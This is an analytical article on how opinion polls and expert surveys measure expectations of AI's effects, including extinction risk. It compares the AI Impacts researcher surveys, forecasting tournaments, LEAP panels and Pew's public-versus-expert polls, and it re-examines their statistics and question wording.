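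Annenberg suggested that AI divided the parties less than other issues because it was new and neither party had a fixed position. That would also explain why the gap could grow so quickly once politicians took sides, but not why liberals became the more worried group. In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, more worried than liberals. Republican voters might instead have turned against AI companies over censorship or lost jobs, and the parties could plausibly change places again under a Democratic president who championed AI.

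Opinion of AI differs by income as well as party. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republican voters and 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Majorities of Democrats (61%), independents (64%) and women without a college degree (60%) had an unfavourable opinion. General opinion of AI seems to vary more with income and party than fear of extinction does.

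### Is the rest of the world as pessimistic?

For the broadest international survey, the World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% of the world's population thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% thought it would mostly harm them. The remaining third gave neither answer. Optimism was more common in countries with strong technology industries, and distrust was more common in low-income regions.

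These global figures are a poor guide to American opinion, because Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) ranks the countries from most sceptical to most optimistic, a range that a single average doesn't show. The interviews also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Americans became much more negative about AI between 2018 and 2023, and people in other countries may have done the same since they were interviewed.

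More recent national polls suggest that American pessimism is not unique. In Australia, 52% of people thought in 2024 that AI's potential risks to society outweighed its benefits, and 45% thought the opposite, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024). ABC News found a wider split in the United States two years later, 57% to 42%. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic impact and one in five expected it to create civil unrest. But Australia and Britain are a poor guide to opinion in India or Nigeria, because both are rich, English-speaking countries whose people read much the same news about AI as Americans do.

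None of these polls asked about humanity. The World Risk Poll asked about people in the respondent's own country, the Lowy Institute about society, and King's College London about the economy. The Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers some thirty countries, asks mainly about products and services that use AI and about people's own lives and jobs. Like most recent American polls, these polls do not show what people expect for humanity in the long run.

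On 10 September 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect, which differs from the wording it uses in the United States. People can consider an event realistic without expecting it, so a "realistic" answer is closer in meaning to Public First's "at least a moderate risk" than to the view of Americans who call extinction likely. The question also doesn't measure how concerned people are.

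Britons seem to have reacted to that month's warnings in the same direction as American liberals. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, although "impact" covers jobs and schools as well as survival. At least some similar countries therefore share the American lean towards expecting harm, but there is no sound basis for applying the American figures on extinction to other countries.

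## What do AI researchers expect when asked the same question?

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, about two thirds of AI researchers thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to be good than bad for humanity, but most also saw at least a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad. Among other groups of experts, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something close to it, ranges from under 1% to 25%.

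### The question and its results since 2016

Like Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, researchers assume that HLMI will exist at some point, but they divide 100% among the five outcomes instead of choosing one. A mostly hopeful researcher can answer 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst, and the 5% is still recorded.

AI Impacts has published survey results from three years. Grace and colleagues also give the medians from a separate 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

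| Year | Researchers who took part | Response rate | "Extremely good", median | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 20% | 5% | |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 20% | 2% | |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 9% |

The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both years.

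The 2019 median of 2% is weak evidence that researchers were less worried that year, because people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the median move in jumps. For example, if 49% of a group answers 2% or less and the next few people answer 5%, the median is 5%, but it drops to 2% if a few people in every hundred change their answer from 5% to 2%.

Nobody seems to have published a newer round of the survey, though AI Impacts ran it again in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, still described them as "coming soon". The table's figures are therefore old and can't show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

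There is one sign that AI researchers have become more uneasy. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a preference about pace doesn't show how likely someone thinks a disaster is.

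### The 2023 answers in detail

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives both averages for the 2,704 researchers who answered the graded outcome question. The table also includes the 2019 medians.

| Outcome | Median, 2019 (%) | Median, 2023 (%) | Mean, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 10 | 23 |
| On balance good | 27 | 25 | 29 |
| More or less neutral | 16 | 20 | 21 |
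| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Extremely bad | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Each researcher's answers add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians add up to only 75% in each year, because the median for each outcome can come from a different researcher. The means are therefore the better guide to the overall balance. They are 52% for good outcomes and 27% for bad outcomes.

Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In 2023, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48.4% of these optimists gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. This group made up about 33% of all researchers (0.683 × 0.484), and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of pessimists gave an "extremely good" outcome at least a 5% chance.

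Thirty-eight percent of researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. Seniority made little difference. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance was 56% among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, almost the same as among all researchers, and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field.

Yet 55% of the 671 researchers whom AI Impacts asked said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think that most people fear the wrong things and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, so this result is compatible with the others.

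### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

An "extremely bad" outcome need not be extinction, so AI Impacts also asked each researcher about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher received one of three versions of this question, chosen at random.

| What researchers judged in 2023 | Respondents | Median (%) | Mean (%) | Gave at least 10% (%) |
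|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 | 47 |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 | 41 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing this | 661 | 10 | 19.4 | 51 |

The general version has the same median as "extremely bad" in the graded outcome question. Grace and colleagues suggest on this basis that most of the extremely bad outcomes researchers had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. The means fit this reading less well, because the general version's mean of 16.2% is nearly twice the 9% for "extremely bad". The gap can't be explained by different people answering the two questions, since nearly everyone answered both types.

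The word "disempowerment" may explain part of the difference. If machines ran the world permanently but treated people kindly, some researchers would consider humanity disempowered without calling the outcome extremely bad. The question format may also matter, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people consider the alternatives, while a question about a single event draws attention to that event.

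Another difference between the questions should have narrowed the gap. Researchers had to assume that HLMI will exist when they answered the graded outcome question, but not when they answered the extinction question. Anyone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist therefore has a reason to give extinction a lower figure.

The version about losing control suggests that researchers, like YouGov's respondents, are prone to the conjunction fallacy, because naming a specific cause seems to have raised their estimates. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could end humanity, and terrorists with an AI-designed virus would be another. The chance of extinction through loss of control therefore can't be higher than the chance of extinction from AI in general, but researchers gave it a mean 3.2 points higher. The margin of error for the difference, calculated from the spread of the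 answers, is

1.96 × √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 2.3 points

so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Either most researchers who fear such an outcome expect it within a century, or they gave the time limit little thought.

Answers to the extinction question also cast doubt on an apparent fall in concern after 2022. On the graded outcome question, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9% in a year, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts had invited authors from six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave similar answers to everyone else. Over the same period, the mean probability given to extinction or disempowerment went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that version in 2022, so the margin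 of error for the change is about 3.8 points, but a fall of 5 points, as on the graded question, would probably still have been visible.

### Do the researchers who reply think like the rest?

With a 15% response rate, the results would be distorted if people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering the roughly 20,000 authors it contacted $50 each and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

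AI Impacts argues, correctly, that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. The 95% completion rate among people who answered at least one question is stronger evidence against bias. If sceptics disliked questions about extinction enough to avoid the survey, more of those who started it should have quit when they reached those questions.

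Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Their answers are even better evidence because they had little prior interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about those impacts "a great deal".

On the graded outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" would still be at least 5% under a harsher assumption. If this 10.3% were all worried people who gave that outcome at least 5%, removing them would leave about 47.5% of the original total who gave it at least 5%, against 42.2% who gave it less.

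However, these tests cover only people who took part, and the other 85% could differ from them for reasons that have nothing to do with an interest in AI safety. If 52% of the non-respondents would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, compared with 42% of respondents, the median for all researchers would fall below 5%:

0.15 × 42 + 0.85 × 52 ≈ 50.5

A gap of ten points is plausible, but it would probably lower the median only to the next common answer, perhaps 2% or 3%. The survey is therefore strong evidence that concern reaches well beyond a small group of activists, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 5%.

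The known differences in response rates bias the results in different directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and gave less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimate of that risk.

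Katja Grace defends her own survey in the FAQ, so the FAQ is not an independent review. But outsiders can check her figures because the anonymized answers are public, and AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with its code, in December 2024.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Some critics suspect that researchers write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. They cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which graduates who saw example odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave far lower figures. But those graduates also had to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

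AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny chance. This argument is persuasive about the median, but it doesn't show that researchers would still answer 5% if they first had to compare extinction with other unlikely events.

The FAQ also argues that reflection doesn't seem to make the fear disappear, because researchers who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher figures. But people who already found the danger plausible are more likely to have kept thinking about it. To test the effect of reflection, AI Impacts would have to randomly assign some researchers to study the question before answering.

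### Can AI researchers forecast AI's effects?

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, which also depend on governments, companies and armies. A computer scientist may know no more about these than anyone else. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also gave researchers little time to think about them. Its introduction estimated that the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

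Researchers' forecasts about the technology have also been unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. Because these forecasts can change so much in one year, researchers' expectations about AI's consequences deserve at least as much caution.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproves this whether or not the worry is justified. Second, governments must act on somebody's guess about the future, and a large group of well-informed people may guess better than whoever happens to be in charge. The first argument is sound, but the second is weaker because AI researchers have no good record of predicting social change.

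*Superforecasters* have proved unusually accurate at predicting events over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought them together with experts on the risks being forecast. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk in general.

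The confidence interval for the median runs from 0.10% to 0.75% among the 88 superforecasters and from 1.9% to 14% among the 15 specialists in existential risk, so the difference between those two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for AI experts, 0.49% to 10%, is so wide that their true median could be close to that of either group.

It is hard to say whose estimate deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon settled, such as elections, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. Their skill at judging familiar kinds of events may not carry over to an unprecedented one. But experts on a danger may overestimate it because they spend their days thinking about it.

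This disagreement is hard to settle by argument. In 2023 the same institute brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and forecasters who were sceptical. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between their forecasts of an existential catastrophe. They were closer on whether AI would have severe negative effects, such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction, within the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave this a 30% chance and the median concerned forecaster 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage and whether it would be permanent, and less about whether it could happen at all.

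### Expert panels since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers alongside superforecasters. LEAP doesn't use the graded outcome question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked panelists in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It asked for separate estimates under slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

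| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the chances of a catastrophe, not of extinction alone. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count, though most people would survive it. Everyone dying within five years would also count, so an expert whose answers are consistent can't give that a higher chance than the catastrophe. The 10% is best read as a rough upper limit on the chance the median expert would give to extinction within five years if progress were rapid.

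The fivefold difference between the two worlds by 2100 suggests that one reason experts disagree is that they differ on when very capable AI will arrive. Two people with the same views about what such AI would do could still give different overall estimates if one expects it soon and the other doesn't. The graded outcome question avoids this problem because respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist.

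Combining the two rows into one figure is also difficult, because it would require the experts' probability of rapid progress. The institute originally reported that experts gave such a scenario a 23% chance by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the scenario best matched reality, and it changed its wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

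In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's later forecasts of the benefits of rapid AI progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Like many researchers in 2023, these experts are hopeful but also seriously worried about disaster.

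MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much more alarming result: 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. However, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, so a very costly cyberattack would qualify even if nobody died.

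Even so, these experts look gloomier than the LEAP panel. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 there would be an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened at all, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The results are compatible if a single disaster would count under many of the 18 risks. Otherwise, asking about each type of risk separately may have raised the estimates, much as naming a cause did in the AI Impacts survey.

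### Who counts as an expert?

The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing such disasters. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median for AI researchers in 2023.

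| Group | Year | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 655 authors at leading AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
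| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is about 66 times the lowest, but the groups judged different events. The leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. It covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and at least one leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The leaders also answered more than three years after the tournament, and AI had advanced a great deal in that time.

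Wording can't account for the whole gap between the safety leaders and the AI researchers, since both groups estimated the risk of disempowerment as well as extinction. Selection probably matters more. Few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so safety leaders would give high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk. One critic of the survey also objected that the organizers had mostly invited people who share a particular outlook. Selection may also lower the AI researchers' estimates, because someone who thinks AI is likely to end humanity may not want to help build it.

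Leaders who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences over timing therefore account statistically for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

Computer scientists outside the leading machine-learning venues seem about as hopeful as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But only 327 of the 6,323 people in that field, about 5%, took part.

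A claim about what "experts" expect therefore means little unless readers know which experts it covers. Researchers who publish at AI venues are the right group for learning whether people who build AI share the public's fears, and their sample is by far the largest. No group is the obvious choice for the most accurate forecast. Superforecasters have the best forecasting record and safety specialists have studied the danger most closely, but nobody has shown which matters more for an event that has never happened.

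## How far apart are the public and the experts?

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI's overall impact, but they also consider a major AI-driven harm event more likely. In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, while the median member of the public put it at 35%. Many other comparisons between the two groups are misleading because they use numbers that measure different things.

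### A share of people is not a probability

In 2018, 12% of Americans expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". GovAI compared them with AI researchers, who in 2016 had given an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%, but pointed out that the two groups had answered in different ways. The 12% is the share of people who picked one outcome, while the 9% is an average probability, so the similar figures don't show that the public and the experts were about equally worried.

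If researchers give the worst of five outcomes an average probability of 9%, the share who would pick it as the likeliest could be anywhere from zero to almost 45%. Suppose every researcher gave the outcomes probabilities of 25%, 35%, 20%, 11% and 9%, from best to worst. All of them would then pick "on balance good". If instead 9% of researchers were certain of the worst outcome and the rest gave it no chance, 9% would pick it. The share could reach almost 45% because one of five outcomes can be the likeliest with a probability of just over 20%. Almost 45% of researchers could each give the worst outcome that probability, and the average would still be 9% if the rest gave it no chance.

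The public's figure is just as hard to convert into a probability. Of the Americans who picked one of the five outcomes, 14% picked the worst. If they all picked the outcome they thought most likely, the public's average probability for the worst outcome could have been anywhere from about 3% to 57%.

In 2023, only one in ten researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, and some of those probably thought another outcome was more likely. So if researchers had been asked to pick the most likely outcome, probably fewer than 10% would have picked the worst one. The public seems to have been more inclined to expect the worst, although the two surveys were five years apart.

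Both groups have also been asked for probabilities. In June 2023, American respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 26% on average, with a median of 15%. That autumn, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years and got a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%. The researchers' question covered more outcomes and a longer period, which should have raised their estimates, but the public's estimates were still higher.

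However, this result depends on how the pollster asked the question. When Public First offered Americans a short list of percentages in March 2023, the median answer was 1%, lower than the researchers' median. So it is unclear whether the typical American thought extinction more likely than the typical AI researcher did.

### Recalculating the experts' score

Outcome scores put picked outcomes and probabilities on one scale. For a researcher who gives probabilities, the score is

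2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

GovAI reports an average of +0.08 for the researchers surveyed in 2016 and −0.17 for the public in 2018. These figures put both groups close to neutral and 0.25 points apart, but the researchers' average does not fit the other published results.

According to GovAI, researchers gave an extremely good outcome an average probability of 27% and an extremely bad one 9%. These two outcomes alone add 2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = +0.36 to the score. For the total to be +0.08, researchers would have had to give "on balance bad" a probability 28 points higher than "on balance good". Bad outcomes as a whole would then have been 10 points more likely than good ones, but GovAI concludes that the researchers expected more benefit than harm.

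The medians from 2016 also suggest a higher score. From best to worst, they were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%. Rescaling them to 100% gives

(2 × 20 + 25 − 10 − 2 × 5) / 80 ≈ +0.56

A later paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), supports this, giving the 2016 researchers a score of +0.52. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who ran the 2018 public survey, co-wrote it. The paper doesn't explain the earlier +0.08, which can't be reproduced from the published figures and is probably a mistake.

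The table gives scores for the three years with enough data. For 2023, the second column uses the mean probability of each outcome, which gives the same result as averaging everyone's scores, apart from rounding.

| Researchers surveyed in | Score from rescaled medians | Score from individual answers or means |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +0.56 | +0.52 (GovAI: +0.08) |
| 2019 | +0.71 | +0.59 |
| 2023 | +0.27 | +0.39 |

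Medians are only a rough substitute, since they gave too high a score in two years and too low a score in the third. The second column shows that researchers were about midway between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good" in 2016 and 2019, and somewhat less hopeful in 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that the rise between 2016 and 2019 was small enough to be due to chance.

With the corrected score, the gap between researchers in 2016 and the public in 2018 is 0.69 points, nearly three times the gap based on GovAI's figures. There is no score for the public in 2023, so nobody can tell whether the gap has since narrowed.

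Even these scores don't measure quite the same thing. A researcher who gives the outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% has a score of +0.9, but would score +2 if asked to pick only the most likely outcome. Picking one outcome makes individual views look more extreme, which could move the public's average either way. Only asking both groups the same question in the same format would reliably fix this.

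### What happens when both groups answer the same question?

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so they are a broader group than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the expert results describe only those who replied.

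Fifty-six percent of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, while 15% of experts and 35% of the public expected a negative one. When the five answers are scored from +2 to −2 and people who were not sure are left out, the experts average +0.66 and the public −0.35. This gap of 1.01 points is wider than the gap over HLMI, although this question covers only one country and 20 years.

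Pew Research Center (2025) also published both groups' answers about particular areas of life, which can be scored in the same way:

| AI's impact over 20 years on | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | −0.27 | +0.95 | 1.22 |
| The economy | −0.24 | +0.94 | 1.18 |
| Medical care | +0.38 | +1.29 | 0.91 |
| School education | −0.25 | +0.63 | 0.88 |
| Personal relationships | −0.74 | −0.28 | 0.46 |
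| The news people get | −0.75 | −0.53 | 0.22 |
| Elections | −0.91 | −0.82 | 0.09 |

The experts expect AI to bring large benefits for work, the economy and medicine, but they are about as pessimistic as the public about its effect on elections and nearly as pessimistic about its effect on news. The two groups also share some present-day worries. For example, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

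Pew Research Center asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years, which was the closest it came to asking about catastrophe. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* reports that 35% of the public and 20% of experts considered this extremely or very likely, and another 32% and 30%, respectively, considered it somewhat likely. Half of the experts therefore thought major harm at least somewhat likely, even though most experts expected AI to be good for the country. The groups differed most in how many called major harm unlikely, at 46% of experts and 18% of the public.

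### Who expects more disasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gives the opposite result. In May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The difference between "major harm" and an event with a defined threshold may explain much of this. The threshold of fifty deaths is low, since a single failure in a power grid or an air traffic control system could exceed it. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An expert could think such an accident almost inevitable within 25 years without calling it major harm to humans in general. People who know less about where AI is used may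 find it harder to imagine a specific accident, even if AI makes them uneasy.

Two other differences could matter. AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, which may have made experts more worried about accidents. Also, most of the roughly 1,400 people in the panel's public group were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weighting can't correct for their unusual interest in forecasting.

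The public could again give higher estimates than the experts for much larger disasters. The median expert's estimate falls from 62% for a harm event to between 1% and 5% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, depending on how fast AI progresses. The public may distinguish less sharply between smaller and larger disasters. The median estimate for human extinction in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey was 15%, compared with the public group's 35% for a much smaller disaster. These two estimates involve different people, years and deadlines, so the comparison is only suggestive. The institute's summary of the survey gives only the experts' estimate for the larger catastrophe, so publishing the public group's estimate could test the idea.

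In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts, 69.8% of its superforecasters and 42.0% of its public participants also said they expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' figure is almost the same as in Pew's survey, but the public's is 25 points higher, so the gap between experts and the public is about 16 points instead of 39.

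Americans in general have not become that much more hopeful. In Pew's surveys, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. The panel's members probably differ from other Americans, either because people interested in AI were more likely to join or because answering questions about it every month has changed their views. Pew's figure for the public is therefore the better measure of national opinion.

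As in Pew's survey, the two groups agree on some harms. About two thirds of the panel's experts (68.4%) and public group (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Who expects advanced AI sooner?

Americans surveyed in 2018 expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive decades earlier than researchers surveyed in 2016 did. GovAI combined the Americans' forecasts into a single curve, which reached a 50% chance in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for the researchers.

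The difference is even clearer in the raw answers. The median American gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing within 10 years and a 70% chance within 20. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median researcher who answered in the same format gave 1% and 10%. Researchers consistently expect HLMI later when they give the probability for a fixed year, as they did here, than when they give the year for a fixed probability. If the format affects the public in the same way, it should have made their dates later.

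In GovAI's full results, about 20% of the Americans surveyed gave HLMI a 40–60% chance of existing within 10 years, while 39% gave it a higher chance and 27% a lower one. Some may have answered around 50% because they had no idea, but that can't fully explain the results, since more people thought HLMI likely than unlikely even without the middle answers.

The public's less demanding definition of HLMI doesn't explain much of the gap either. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave newly recruited researchers a similar definition, under which machines must do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. This is somewhat harder to meet than the public's definition, because a machine must outperform a typical surgeon at surgery rather than a typical person. These researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The same calculation gives 2058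 for the 2016 forecast, which used the strictest definition, so the easier definition brought researchers no closer to the public's date of 2026.

In a survey by Toby Walsh, which GovAI cites, the median AI expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave an even chance by 2039.

By 2026 the public's forecasts were more cautious than the experts', at least on a narrower question. The LEAP panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

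The public also expected slightly less progress in the near future. The median forecasts for the longest tasks that AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. METR announced on 8 May, before the survey closed, that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The same pattern appears in forecasts of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society, experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25. Nine months earlier, the same people had given averages of 7.86, 7.50 and 7.18, so the public's average had hardly changed while the other two had risen noticeably.

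The reversal may have happened because experts' forecasts moved earlier while the public's changed little over the past decade. Between 2016 and 2023, the year by which AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047. But the evidence for a reversal is incomplete, because the 2018 survey asked about machines that can do almost any job and the 2026 panel asked about software tasks. Someone could expect HLMI soon without knowing how quickly AI is improving on METR's benchmark. A pollster would have to repeat the 2018 question to find out whether the public now expects HLMI later than experts do.

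### Why are experts more optimistic?

Differences in question format and definitions explain little of the gap between the public and the experts. In Pew's survey, both groups chose from the same answers, and the gap was still large. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave two groups of researchers different definitions of HLMI and found no significant difference between their outcome scores. Only 84 of the researchers recontacted from 2016 responded, so one group was small and the study could have missed a modest effect. But only a large effect could explain a gap of 0.69 points.

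Part of the gap arises because most AI experts are men, who are more optimistic about AI than women are. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The overall figure of 56% for experts implies that about three quarters of those surveyed were men. If half had been women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been 33 points instead of 39.

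Experts may also be optimistic because they make money from AI. If so, those at companies should be much more optimistic than those at universities. The difference was only 8 percentage points, with 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expecting a positive impact. University experts were still more than three times as likely as the public to be optimistic. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since academics may consult for companies, hope to work for them or depend on AI for grants and prestige.

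Trust in AI companies explains even less of the gap in optimism. Six in ten university experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet 55% of these experts and only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country. Trust in government differed a little more, with 62% of the public and 53% of all experts having little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. That 9-point difference can't easily explain the 39-point difference in optimism between all experts and the public.

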